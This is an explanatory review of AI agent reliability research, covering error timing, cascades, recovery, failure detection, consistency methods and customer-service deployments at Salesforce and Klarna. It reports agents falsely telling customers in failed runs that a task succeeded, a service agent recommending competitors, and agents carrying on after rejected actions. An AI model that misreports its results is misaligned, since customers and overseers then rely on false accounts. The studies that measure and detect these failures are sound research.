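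Some failures in this collection had causes outside the agents' decisions. In 26 of one system's 58 runs, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and ended the run. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had given.

In the 1,794-run study, Zhao and colleagues located the decisive error, the one that determined the failure, at a median of step 7 in failed runs with a median length of 27 steps. Wang and colleagues cite this as further evidence that the first error usually comes early, but the decisive error need not be the first. For terminal tasks, TRAVERSE reports a similar figure for the first mistake, a median of step 7 in flawed runs with a median length of 24 steps. In software repair, however, the median first mistake is at step 14 and the median run has 23 steps, so agent failures do not start early in every type of task.

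### Whether one error causes the next

After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software tasks and 5.3% in terminal tasks. After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4% and 58.1%, about 14 and 11 times as high. Rahman and colleagues interpret this as errors spreading from step to step.

Hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if no mistake affected another. Suppose an agent gets 2% of its steps wrong in nine runs out of ten, and 65% wrong in the tenth because the task is beyond it. Within each run, every step is independent of the last. Yet across all the runs, a step is wrong 51% of the time after a wrong step and 4.4% of the time after a correct one, or nearly 12 times as often.

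The timing of first mistakes is evidence against this simple version. An agent that got 65% of its steps wrong from the start would usually make its first mistake at step 1 or 2, but the real runs tend to go wrong later, so something changes partway through. The first mistake may spoil the steps that follow, or the agent may reach a part of the task it can't do.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that watch a run and predict whether it will fail. It compared successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model, as Lee did, to remove differences between tasks. It scored the programs on discrimination, where guessing scores 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues applied the same measure to agents' confidence.

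The paper's opening example shows how differences in task difficulty can inflate this score. An agent solved one task nine times in ten and another once in ten. A predictor that assigns a 10% risk to every run of the first task and a 90% risk to every run of the second scores 0.90 over all twenty runs. Within either task it scores 0.5, because it assigns every run the same risk.

The same thing happened in real data. On about 80,000 software runs by Llama 3 models, a predictor given the first five turns scored 0.69 overall but only 0.54 among runs of the same task by the same model. After 20 turns, the scores were 0.75 and 0.65. On 67,000 runs by a Qwen model, the score among runs of the same task stayed at about 0.50 throughout the first 20 turns. A predictor given only how often a model had failed each task in its other runs scored 0.945 on the Llama data. In τ²-bench's customer-service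 tasks, differences in task difficulty alone could produce scores of 0.94 or more.

These results don't rule out cascades. The predictors relied mainly on surface features such as message length and error words, so they could easily miss a false assumption like the one in the website run. But the results show that differences between tasks can dominate this kind of data. To find out how much of the 11- to 14-fold increase isn't due to these differences, Rahman and colleagues would need to recalculate it within repeated runs of the same task. Lee compared calls within the same run and found that one departure from the usual tools only about doubled the chance of another, though this comparison measured departures and not mistakes.

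The types of mistake offer some further support for cascades. Reasoning and planning errors make up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions, such as invalid commands, make up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. This fits agents adopting a bad plan and then issuing commands that can't work. The Gemini judge also classed 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run as fresh, compared with 39% in the last third.

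Part of that shift comes from how mistakes are counted and classified. A first mistake can't be the result of an earlier one, so early mistakes are bound to include more independent ones. One bad plan can also produce a dozen rejected commands, each counted separately. And a judge that reads the whole run may label one mistake as the cause of another just because it came first.

An experiment like the one Lee proposes could settle the question by continuing a failed run many times, with and without its first mistake corrected. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, came close to this with EvoCUA-32B, an agent that operates a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard. They took failed runs, used a model to find where each had gone wrong, and restarted the agent from the step before. This succeeded more often than starting the task over, especially when the agent had only a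 few attempts, so the work before the error was evidently worth keeping. But they didn't continue the runs from just after the error, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage the error did.

### Whether "unrecoverable" is justified

For each failed run, Zhao and colleagues marked three points: the decisive error, the step after which the run was "unrecoverable", and the first visible sign of trouble. The medians were step 7, about step 12 and about step 16. Within a run, the median gap between the first two points was one step, although 239 of the 1,184 failed runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps after the error.

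The term "point of no return" overstates what the method can show. Zhao and colleagues explain that it means only that they saw no successful recovery afterwards, not that recovery was impossible. Every failed run therefore has such a point. In the website run it was step 6, but nothing in the published record suggests that the agent couldn't have copied its pages into a repository at step 23. Resuming such runs many times from the marked point would show whether any of them can still succeed.

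Experiments on desktop agents give another reason to treat an agent's failure to recover as only weak evidence that it was unable to. Bang and colleagues took successful runs, led the agent astray partway through, and measured whether it restored the earlier state. Agents seldom did so on their own, and EvoCUA-32B did so less than 1% of the time. Explicit instructions to go back raised the rate by an average of 17.9 percentage points across the agents and tests.

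Those instructions made the job easier than it would be in practice, because they showed the agent which state to restore. A deployed agent would first have to find where it went wrong. The benefit for whole tasks was also small. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, a difference that chance could explain, and EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. An agent can make matters worse if it tries to return to an earlier state and ends up in a different one.

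### Finding the mistake automatically

A company can't have people read every run, so it would help if a model could find the first mistake. Rahman and colleagues tested six models on this. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software runs, finding the first mistake in 26.8% of the flawed ones, and GPT-5.5 did best on terminal runs, with 32.3%. The models did better on the much shorter biology runs, where GPT-5.5 found the first mistake in 63.2%. In 48.7% of the software runs, GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake. All six models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which may do better.

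The models also struggled with the simpler question of whether a run contained a mistake. The paper scores this with F1, which combines the share of flagged runs that were flawed with the share of flawed runs that were flagged. About half of the software runs were flawed, so a model that flagged every run would score 67.5%. Only GPT-5.5 scored higher, at 69.9%.

Catching a failure in progress is harder still. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of each run and asked whether the run had already passed the point of no return. Even when given the task's requirements, the model recognized only 28.8% of the runs that had. It warned before that point in fewer than 9% of failures.

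Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to label each step as correct or wrong. It learned from 1,904 annotated runs, first by imitating written analyses that matched the labels and then by reinforcement learning. Since about 90% of steps are correct, a model that approved everything would look accurate. The reward for a flawed run is therefore the share of correct steps that Scout approves times the share of wrong steps that it catches, so approving every step earns nothing. On runs held back from training, Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models.

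It also helped to choose among an agent's finished attempts:

| Test | Attempts per task | One attempt | Chosen by Scout | Chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 | 81.8% | 90.2% | 84.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 3 | 75.6% | 78.0% | 75.8% |
| BixBench (biology) | 16 | 50.1% | 53.2% | – |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is substantial, although it amounts to seven or eight of the 89 tasks. The single-attempt figure on SWE-bench is Claude Opus 4.6's score. Gemini 3.5 Flash alone scored 76.8%, only 1.2 points below Scout's selection.

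These results don't show that locating mistakes is useful, because Scout chose among attempts by estimating whether each was correct as a whole. The method also needs several complete attempts. That works for software, where each attempt can run in a disposable copy of the project, but a customer-service agent would need a copy of the company's systems.

### From coding to customer service

The timing of mistakes doesn't generalize well to customer service, where Qi and colleagues found that critical errors often come in the middle of a run or later. These errors are also easier to find. Seven models located the critical error in 41.5% to 52.5% of failed customer-service runs on τ²-bench, compared with 7.0% to 17.4% of failures on long software tasks. Human annotators also agreed more often on the customer-service runs, which were about a quarter as long.

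Recovery rates from coding are an even poorer guide, and the failed runs that Qi and colleagues annotated can't be used to estimate a rate for customer service. Feedback also differs between the two settings. A booking system may reject a forbidden change, much as a test exposes faulty code, but it will accept a valid refund for the wrong customer. The change may be hard to reverse, which is why Cuadron and colleagues placed SABER's checks before state-changing actions. Even when the system rejects an action, the agent may carry on anyway, as in the bank access request that Li and colleagues describe.

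Of the findings, silent failure has the best direct evidence in customer service. Rahman and colleagues call a failure silent if its last step looks correct, and about 84% of failed software and terminal runs met that definition. That figure is hard to interpret because a failed run with no marked mistake automatically counts as silent, and such runs could make up half of the total.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) looked instead at what agents told the customer at the end of 9,876 τ²-bench runs. The agent claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed shop runs, or about one in ten of all runs in each domain. In telecom, it did so in only 3% of failed runs. Telecom customers can check whether the phone works, which may discourage false claims, but the telecom tasks also differ in other ways. Across models, the rate ranged from 13% of failed runs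 for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

Advani identified these claims by searching the agent's last message for phrases such as "successfully" in runs that had failed. The search could also flag a truthful message about one completed change when the run failed because of another change or a faulty answer key. A manual check of 100 cases matched 92 of the labels.

Models asked to judge the conversation caught few of the agent's false claims. When each method flagged 10% of the test runs for review, the best model judge caught 13% of the false claims, while a simple classifier based on word patterns caught 72%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it did worse when moved between the airline and the shop without retraining. For high-stakes work, Advani recommends checking the agent's claim against the company's records.

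## Attempts to make agents repeat their successes

Agents often miss their own mistakes or fail to repair them, so developers have tried other ways to make them succeed more consistently. They add rules that trigger at known weak points, turn written procedures into programs, give the agent notes from earlier runs, or train the model further. These methods narrow the capability-consistency gap only if they raise pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, by more than they raise pass@k, the chance that at least one does. If both rise equally, the agent solves more tasks but the gap stays the same.

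### Rules at the points where earlier runs failed

One task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires an agent to write a small data server and leave it running. In one failed run, the agent wrote a working server, sent it a test request, got the right answer and stopped. But the server was running inside the agent's command session, so it shut down when the session ended.

Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *FIRE*, wrote a rule for such cases. Software around the agent reads the task description and monitors the agent's commands. If the task calls for a lasting service and the agent tries to stop too soon, the software tells it to restart the server in a separate session and test it again with a later command. On a run with this rule, the agent did so and passed all seven tests. Other rules block actions, such as one for recovering a damaged database that prevents the agent from opening the original until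 it has made a complete copy.

Agarwal and Jain ran three versions of GPT-5.6 twice on each of 87 tasks, with and without rules:

| Model | pass@2 | pass^2 | Gap (points) | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna (cheapest) | 69.0% → 72.4% | 50.6% → 54.0% | 18.4 → 18.4 | −5.2% |
| Terra | 73.6% → 80.5% | 55.2% → 60.9% | 18.4 → 19.5 | +0.9% |
| Sol (most expensive) | 86.2% → 87.4% | 64.4% → 73.6% | 21.8 → 13.8 | +47.7% |

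The gap narrowed only for Sol. The group of tasks that Sol solved both times gained nine tasks and lost one. Chance alone would produce such a split about 2% of the time, although this is the best of three results. Sol's rules were also much broader. They were triggered on 81 of the 87 tasks, compared with 15 for Terra and 12 for Luna, and this breadth probably explains most of the extra cost.

An interruption might help whatever it tells the agent, so Agarwal and Jain also tested the content of the rules. They took the 14 tasks that Terra's rules cover and made 28 new attempts under each of five conditions:

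| Condition | Success |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 39% |
| The real rules | 61% |
| General advice to review the work, at the same moments | 36% |
| An instruction to verify the result before stopping | 39% |
| A request to reconsider the solution | 43% |

The specific instructions seem to work better than general advice. Their 25-point advantage has a 95% interval of 7 to 46 points, though a second test of the same difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.061). The rules also can't supply missing knowledge. The agent followed the prescribed procedure in 22 runs and still failed in 10 of them.

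The rules have not been tested on unfamiliar tasks. Agarwal and Jain wrote them from failures on Terminal-Bench and then made new attempts at tasks from the same benchmark, which they acknowledge doesn't establish that the rules generalize. They write that the rules contain no task names or task file paths, but the published code looks for files called "hello.html" and "mystery.c", so some rules may fit particular tasks closely.

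Both authors are cofounders of Failproof AI, which develops the software that applies the rules, so they have a financial interest in the results. They have published the rules and the outcome of every attempt, which lets others check the counts. A company whose customers keep making the same few requests might not need rules that work on unfamiliar tasks, but it would still have to test its rules on new customers.

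### Turning a written procedure into a program

Many companies give an agent its procedure as a long text and rely on the agent to follow every step. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for assigning patients to one of two care programmes. A patient qualifies for complex care if they have a high risk score or have recently had acute treatment. The agent receives the whole procedure and collects the doctor's referral, the medical record and notes on recent treatment. It can go wrong by reading "or" as "and", or by following the doctor's request for the other programme when the treatment notes should decide.

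The Purdue University team's ARTIC system uses a language model to split such a text into steps. Each step lists the information it may read and the result it must produce. In the compiled version, one step calculates the risk score. The next reads only the score and the treatment notes, and decides whether the patient qualifies for complex care. A later step considers the other programme and is the only one that reads the doctor's request. Agents still do the work within steps, but an ordinary Python program chooses the next step, so an agent can't skip one.

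The translation can go wrong, so ARTIC generates test cases and has a model work through the original and compiled versions separately. In one procedure, only certain people could make a referral, but the first compiled version just checked that a referral existed. A test case with a referral from someone without that authority exposed the mistake.

Xu and colleagues tested 488 cases from 11 fields. These are the success rates on the 50 customer-service cases:

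| Model | Original text | Text rewritten for clarity | Compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 52% | 72% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24% | 34% | 66% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64% | 90% | 92% |

For Qwen3, clearer wording alone brought nearly the whole gain. The other two models improved much more when a program controlled the steps.

Xu and colleagues measured consistency, which these customer-service results don't, by running 25 medical cases ten times each. The compiled version succeeded on all ten runs in 18 cases (72%), compared with four (16%) for the text. They don't report pass@10, but average success on a single run, about 88% for the compiled version and 51% for the text, limits what it could be. To reach those averages, the compiled version must have succeeded on some but not all runs in five to seven cases, and the text in at least ten. The gap between pass@10 and success on all ten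 runs was therefore at least 40 points for the text and at most 28 for the compiled version.

The team also disturbed the runs with failed requests to the model and with forced summaries that replaced the earlier record. On medical cases that both versions had passed before, the compiled version still passed every time, while the text version's pass rate fell to 80% under the strongest disturbance. That drop is hard to interpret because the text version was so inconsistent that it would probably have failed some of these cases on a second run without any disturbance.

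Compiling a procedure took a median of less than five minutes and cost under $3 on average with GLM-5 as the compiler. Each agent then had 63% less text to read. But a case now needs several agents, so the 63% reduction doesn't measure the change in total running cost.

Compiling can also lower success rates. On warehouse inspections, Qwen3's success rate fell from 80% with the original text to 50% with the compiled version, and the other two models also scored exactly 50% with the compiled version. The program may have fixed a single reading of the procedure that was wrong for half the cases. Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores in this field to steps that need judgment.

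### Notes learned from earlier runs

In the test used for *TRACE*, the agent is an in-car assistant with 58 tools and 19 rules to follow. Some of the simulated driver's requests are ordinary, some are impossible because a tool or a piece of information is missing, and some are ambiguous. The agent should admit when it can't do something, and settle an ambiguity by checking the car's state or asking the driver. *CAR-bench* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, reports that even leading reasoning models passed fewer than half of the ambiguous tasks consistently, because they acted too soon.

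*TRACE*, led by researchers at Xiaomi, uses one model to compare successful and failed runs and write short notes, called skills, about what made the difference. Each note covers one kind of operation, such as controlling the exterior lights. Without any change to its model, the agent reads a one-line description of each note at every turn and loads the ones it needs.

One driver asked for the headlights because it was dark. Without notes, the agent switched on the low beams. With notes, it first checked the lights and found the low beams already on. It inferred that the driver meant the high beams, asked for the confirmation the rules require, and switched them on.

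| Tasks and model | pass@3 | pass^3 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, GPT-5.5 | 87.7% → 98.5% | 59.9% → 94.5% | 27.8 → 4.0 |
| Public, GLM-5.2 | 82.7% → 96.8% | 62.8% → 84.8% | 19.9 → 12.0 |
| Hidden, GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.7% → 83.3% | 50.0% → 70.0% | 16.7 → 13.3 |

The fall from 27.8 points to 4.0 is much less impressive than it looks, because the notes came from runs on the same public tasks. The organisers' CAR-bench page sets aside 125 of the 254 public tasks for validation, but the team used these to improve the notes too. The team removed memorized answers and task-specific values, but the notes could still fit the kinds of situation that recur in those tasks.

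The 30 hidden tasks are a fairer test. With the notes, the agent solved 21 of them on all three runs, up from 15, and 25 at least once, up from 20. The number of tasks with mixed results fell only from five to four. The notes evidently helped with new tasks, but there is almost no sign that they narrowed the gap. They also raised the average cost of a run from $0.17 to $0.27 and token use by 72%.

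### Training the model on its own attempts

Reinforcement learning changes the model instead of its instructions. It makes the model more likely to repeat successes it already reaches, so it should raise pass^k much more than pass@k, as it seems to have done in Thinkingbox.

*Learning to Use Tools* (2026) shows the same shift on maths problems. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each problem at several stages of training. The share of problems with all 16 answers correct grew, and in one version of training the share with none correct shrank. A model can get none correct and still have the ability to solve the problem, since a model with a 2% success rate will fail all 16 attempts 72% of the time.

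Researchers disagree about whether training can also add new abilities. In earlier work on maths, untrained models caught up with trained ones once both had enough attempts. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, suspected that agents might be different, because an agent can use the result of one action to choose the next. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first find out who directed the film, so extra attempts won't help if it is allowed only one search per attempt.

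Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of searching. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 questions, either by reinforcement learning or by imitation of correct searches. They then gave each version 64 attempts at every test question. With up to five rounds of searching, the results were:

| Training | pass@1, independent searches | pass@64, independent searches | pass@1, dependent searches | pass@64, dependent searches |
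|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 82% | 36.3% | 77% |
| Imitation | 39.8% | 85% | 27.4% | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.8% | 86% | 33.5% | 81% |

On the 100 questions where the second search depends on the first, the agent trained with reinforcement learning solved five that the untrained model had never solved, and no longer solved one that the untrained model had. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the training expanded what the agent can do.

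Six changes are too few to support that conclusion. If each question were equally likely to be gained or lost, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. Among maths problems that the training didn't cover, three were gained and three were lost. At a checkpoint 150 training steps earlier, the trained model led on the dependent searches by only one question.

Even a real gain at 64 attempts might not mean the model has learned a new ability. If training raised the success rate on a question from 0.5% to 5%, the chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts would rise from 27% to 96%. Zhai and colleagues' analysis suggests something like this happened, since they found that training mostly shifted probability among strategies the model already had.

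The study doesn't report pass^k. The training rewarded success on each attempt, but average success on the dependent searches fell slightly, so the training was probably not very effective. It took about 55 hours on a single graphics processor. Unlike notes, training adds no text to each run, but it requires access to the model's weights and an automatic way to score attempts.

### What the agent can no longer do

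An entry in the CAR-bench competition shows what a more rigid agent can gain and lose. Matveev (2026), in *Policy as Code*, wrote the car's rules into the tools wherever known facts settle the answer. The high beams, for instance, won't come on while the fog lights are on. The model still interprets what the driver wants. Matveev's entry and the runner-up used the same model, gpt-oss-120b, on the 30 hidden tasks:

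| Entry | Successful runs | pass@3 | pass^3 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matveev | 57 of 90 | 66.7% | 60.0% | 6.7 |
| Runner-up | 57 of 90 | 76.7% | 50.0% | 26.7 |
| Matveev, with GPT-5.5 | 60 of 90 | 76.7% | 60.0% | 16.7 |

The first two entries had the same average success, so either would serve the average driver equally well. Compared with the other entry, Matveev's agent had three more tasks that it solved in every run and three more that it failed in every run. Matveev suggests that enforcing a single path also "forecloses lucky recoveries", but the entries differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove this. The rigid design was cheaper, at an estimated $0.04 per run against $0.13.

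Compiled procedures carry a similar risk for the whole task, since the program decides which steps exist and what information each one gets. An agent that notices something odd in a step may have no way to act on it. Rules like those in *FIRE*, if they are narrow, leave the agent free until it reaches a known danger point. Agarwal and Jain dropped several broad rules because runs tended to break when those rules fired. The notes in *TRACE* are only advice, which may be why pass@3 rose along with pass^3, but an agent can also ignore them.

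Training can reduce an agent's flexibility without making it more reliable. In Zhai and colleagues' study, the untrained model used an average of 40 different sequences of searches in 64 attempts at the same question. After imitation training, it used 15 and succeeded less often. Reinforcement learning raised the number slightly, to about 46.

### Why a refund has only one attempt

When an agent succeeds in only some attempts, the obvious remedy is to run it several times and keep the best result. This works well for code, where tests or a model such as Scout can choose among the attempts and the developer can delete the rest.

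An agent can't attempt a refund several times and keep only a successful attempt, because each attempt pays out money. If an agent sends refunds to the right account 80% of the time, three independent attempts have a 99.2% chance of including at least one payment to the right account, but also a 48.8% chance of including at least one to the wrong account.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what the agent knows from what it has changed in the world. Software can always restore the agent's record to an earlier point, but it can undo only some of the agent's actions. If the software removes a refund from the record without recovering the money, the agent may issue the refund again.

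An agent can undo some of its actions, for example by cancelling a booking it has just made. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system called SagaLLM that prepares these undo steps in advance and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. The customer may still have to pay a cancellation fee, and an undo step can't change the fact that someone has read an email.

Repeating a single failed call can be risky too. A payment system may complete a refund but lose the connection before confirming it, so the agent sees only an error. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes software that checks whether the change has already happened and lets the agent retry only if it hasn't.

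Another protection is an idempotency key, a label that the agent sends with a request. If the same key arrives twice, the system acts only once. The protection fails if the agent retries with a new key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested this in simulated software tasks where a call had timed out and the agent could see both the valid key and an extra one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra reused the valid key in all 40 decisions. Luna did so in 39 of 40 when the extra key was called an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key".

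## Agents in customer service: what companies have done and what a failure rate costs

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, launched Agentforce, a platform for building agents, in 2024. A year later it added Agent Script, a language that lets a company set some of an agent's steps in advance and leave the rest to the model. According to Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (2025), the aim was to make agents more predictable. A script might require an agent to look up every customer's membership status and order history, but let it interpret the request and word the reply freely. This resembles the compiled procedures of Xu and colleagues, in which a program chooses the next step.

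Salesforce explained its reasons at the end of the year. *In 2025, AI Grew Up — and Learned to Play by the Rules* (2025) calls it a liability in core business operations that language models produce likely results, not guaranteed ones. The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. One of them, Sanjna Parulekar, said, "we all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago", according to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*. Parulekar blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore specific instructions.

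Salesforce denied that it had lost trust in the technology. Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of its AI business, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that a model alone had never been enough. An agent also needs the customer's data, a dependable way of carrying out procedures, and tools for monitoring results. In finance and health care, Thattai said, "90% consistency is not okay."

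That figure seems to refer to average success, and an agent with a 90% average could still be perfectly consistent, like the imaginary agent A. A script can help whether or not the agent is consistent, because it can remove variation between runs or enforce a rule that the agent would otherwise always break. So an improvement from scripts doesn't show that inconsistency was the problem.

### What went wrong in Salesforce's projects

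One of Salesforce's internal agents, which planned computing capacity and didn't deal with customers, produced different plans for the same configurations. Salesforce kept using the model to find and read the configurations, but gave the planning to a mathematical solver.

Pal and Hardebeck, in *How Agentforce Achieved 3–5x Faster Response Times While Solving Enterprise-Scale Architectural Complexity*, describe a customer-service agent for a large retailer. An order could contain several items, each with its own delivery date and status flags, and the model had to work out which flag took precedence. During testing, the retailer found that small changes in a customer's wording could make the model follow a different branch of its instructions. Salesforce's team switched to ordinary code for interpreting orders and choosing the branch, and left the model to handle the conversation.

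Pal and Hardebeck write that this ensured "complete consistency", but they give no success rates from before or after the change. The problem was also partly caused by overlapping directives that had accumulated in the instructions. Clearer wording might have solved much of the problem, as it did for Qwen3 in the customer-service tests by Xu and colleagues.

Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes another problem, which did reach customers. The company had given its own service agent a broad instruction to be helpful, and the agent began recommending competitors' software. Salesforce then told it never to mention another company's product, which made it useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. The company settled on a looser instruction to act in the customer's interest while remaining a Salesforce employee. The original fault came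 from a gap in the instructions, and the strict rule replaced it with a more predictable fault.

In 2026, the main public complaint was that advertised features weren't available. Bloomberg Law's *Salesforce Touts AI Promise Over Reality in SaaSpocalypse Fight* (2026) reported in May that a promotional video showed patients of the University of Chicago's hospital system booking appointments and refilling prescriptions through Agentforce. Patients who called got a keypad menu and then a human scheduler. Gizmodo's *Salesforce Has an AI Vaporware Problem*, which summarises the Bloomberg investigation, adds that anonymous sources blamed product glitches and difficulty getting approval from compliance departments. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, replied that the company had always delivered the technology it marketed.

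Gizmodo found a similar difference at the airline Finnair. In a promotional video, an agent finds a new flight for a customer whose flight was cancelled and offers to confirm the new one. According to Finnair's website, the real agent could tell customers how to change a booking but couldn't change it for them. The airline planned to add that ability later.

Inconsistency may have contributed to these delays. A compliance department has good reason to reject an agent that passes a test one day and fails it the next. But we can't tell from the word "glitches" or from a missing approval whether the agent behaved unpredictably, lacked access to a booking system or broke a privacy rule.

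Salesforce has since added more agents while keeping the scripts. Rijo (2026), in *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats*, reports that the company released seven ready-made agents in September, six of them for general use. The seventh, a sales agent called Hunter, was still in a pilot. Hunter can pursue a goal for weeks, and Rijo notes that Salesforce didn't explain in its announcement how a customer sets the point at which Hunter must ask for approval.

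In June, Salesforce (2026) agreed to buy the company behind Fin, one of the six, for about $3.6 billion. Fin uses a model trained for customer support, and Salesforce says it resolves more requests than the leading general models. A resolution rate is an average, like pass@1, so it doesn't show whether this training also made the agent more consistent.

### Klarna's assistant and its human staff

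Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched a customer-service assistant in early 2024. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reprints the company's results from the first month. The assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and did as much work as 700 full-time employees. Klarna said that customers were as satisfied with it as with people, that repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and that customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of eleven.

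Customers could ask for a person instead of the assistant, and those with complicated problems were probably more likely to do so. The assistant's shorter times and equal satisfaction may therefore be partly due to it handling easier requests.

Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had presented the company's results using an AI-generated version of himself, which he offered as proof that AI could ultimately replace all jobs.

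In 2025, Klarna began hiring again so that customers could always reach a person, according to CoSupport AI's *Klarna's AI Chatbot Saved a Reported $60M*. Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* links the decision to reports of dissatisfied customers and poor support. Siemiatkowski called the decision a shift in priorities towards high-quality human service and denied that Klarna was turning away from AI.

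Neither account mentions an assistant that handled the same request well on one occasion and badly on another. Poor support could mean that the assistant gave wrong answers, lacked the authority to solve a problem, or was correct but unsympathetic. Klarna's published figures are all averages, so they don't show whether its assistant handled the same request inconsistently.

The assistant's workload continued to grow, reaching the equivalent of more than 850 full-time employees by early 2026, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. By July, according to Wilson (2026) in *Klarna’s AI Customer Service Roadmap*, Klarna was moving towards having the assistant handle frequent, repetitive requests and people handle complex or sensitive ones.

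### How teams limit and check their agents

Most deployed agents work under close supervision. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). Their main survey results cover 86 systems in use or in a pilot. About half served a company's own employees and 40% served outside customers, so the results aren't specific to customer service. Respondents could skip any question, and the number of answers per question varies widely.

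Of the 60 respondents who described how long their agents work alone, 68% said that a person intervenes after at most ten steps, and 47% said after fewer than five. In the interviews, teams said they set these limits because the problems are complex, the model's planning is unpredictable, and responses must be quick. A short limit can also contain an error cascade if the person notices the mistake.

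Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the overall sequence of tasks in advance. One insurance agent always looks up a patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks, but it chooses how to carry out each task. Agents that served outside customers had especially tight restrictions, including fixed sequences of actions and human approval at critical steps.

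Human review was the most common way to check agents' work. Among 31 respondents, 74% relied on it, 52% on another model and 42% on fixed rules, with many combining several methods. Two of the interviewed teams had a model rate its confidence in each of the agent's answers. They sent the low-rated answers to experts, along with a random sample of the others.

Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main obstacle to developing agents, but the evidence for this is thin. Only 29 respondents ranked their difficulties. Eleven of them (38%) put "Core Technical Performance" first, a category that includes reliability but also speed, computing resources and the ability to serve more users. Five put compliance and user trust first, and one chose governance. The remaining twelve chose one of the two categories covering data and integration with existing systems, which together slightly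 outnumber technical performance. With so few answers, the 95% interval for the 38% is about 23% to 56%.

The sample also includes only teams that had deployed something. It would exclude any developers whose projects never reached customers because of inconsistency or because their data were never ready.

### Deployments in 2026

Companies were still limiting their agents' authority a year later. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) reports that DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, but people remain responsible for the final analysis.

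The ride company Lyft uses agents for customer support and sends sensitive cases, such as those involving fraud or safety, to people. It doesn't prescribe every step the agents take in other cases. One of its managers told Lorica that an overly scripted agent can't handle situations its developers didn't foresee. Support specialists write the instructions for simple requests, and engineers review them before use.

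Other companies have connected agents to procedures that already worked. Vivint, a home-security company, made an agent available to selected customers in June 2025. According to Salesforce, the agent uses the same automated procedures as Vivint's staff. The model chooses a procedure, and existing software carries it out.

Companies have also reported measurable benefits. SharkNinja, which makes household appliances, told Bloomberg that Agentforce had reduced its service calls by 20%. That reduction could include customers who gave up or found help elsewhere, as well as those whose problem the agent solved. Lorica warns that most such published results come from the companies or their suppliers.

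### Whether pass@1 is all that matters

Each customer usually sees one attempt, so a company can calculate the expected number of failures from pass@1 alone. At a 95% success rate, it should expect about 500 failures in 10,000 requests.

Some customers try again, judging by Klarna's figure for repeat inquiries. Inconsistency is then an advantage, at least when the first attempt did no damage, because the agent may answer correctly the second time where a consistent agent would repeat its mistake.

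Consistency matters more when the company decides which requests to give the agent. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) compares agents to flaky software tests, which can pass on one run and fail on the next even though nothing has changed. If an agent behaves this way, a passed test is weak evidence that it will handle the next customer's request correctly.

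Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests, divided evenly among a hundred types. It tests an agent once on each type, sends every type that failed to its staff, and lets the agent handle the others. Two agents with the same pass@1 would give very different results:

| | Always fails five types, never fails the rest | Fails 5% of the time on every type |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to staff | 500 | about 500 |
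| Requests left to the agent | 9,500 | about 9,500 |
| Failures among those requests | 0 | about 475 |

For the inconsistent agent, the test is no better than choosing five types at random. More testing would reveal its 5% failure rate, but there would be no bad types to remove. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time on one type, a company would need 299 successes in a row. It would also need to repeat the tests after changing the model. Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because newer ones broke their agents.

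Real requests don't fall into such neat types. An agent may succeed on one delayed-flight complaint and always fail on another, and the company can separate the two only if it can tell them apart before the agent starts.

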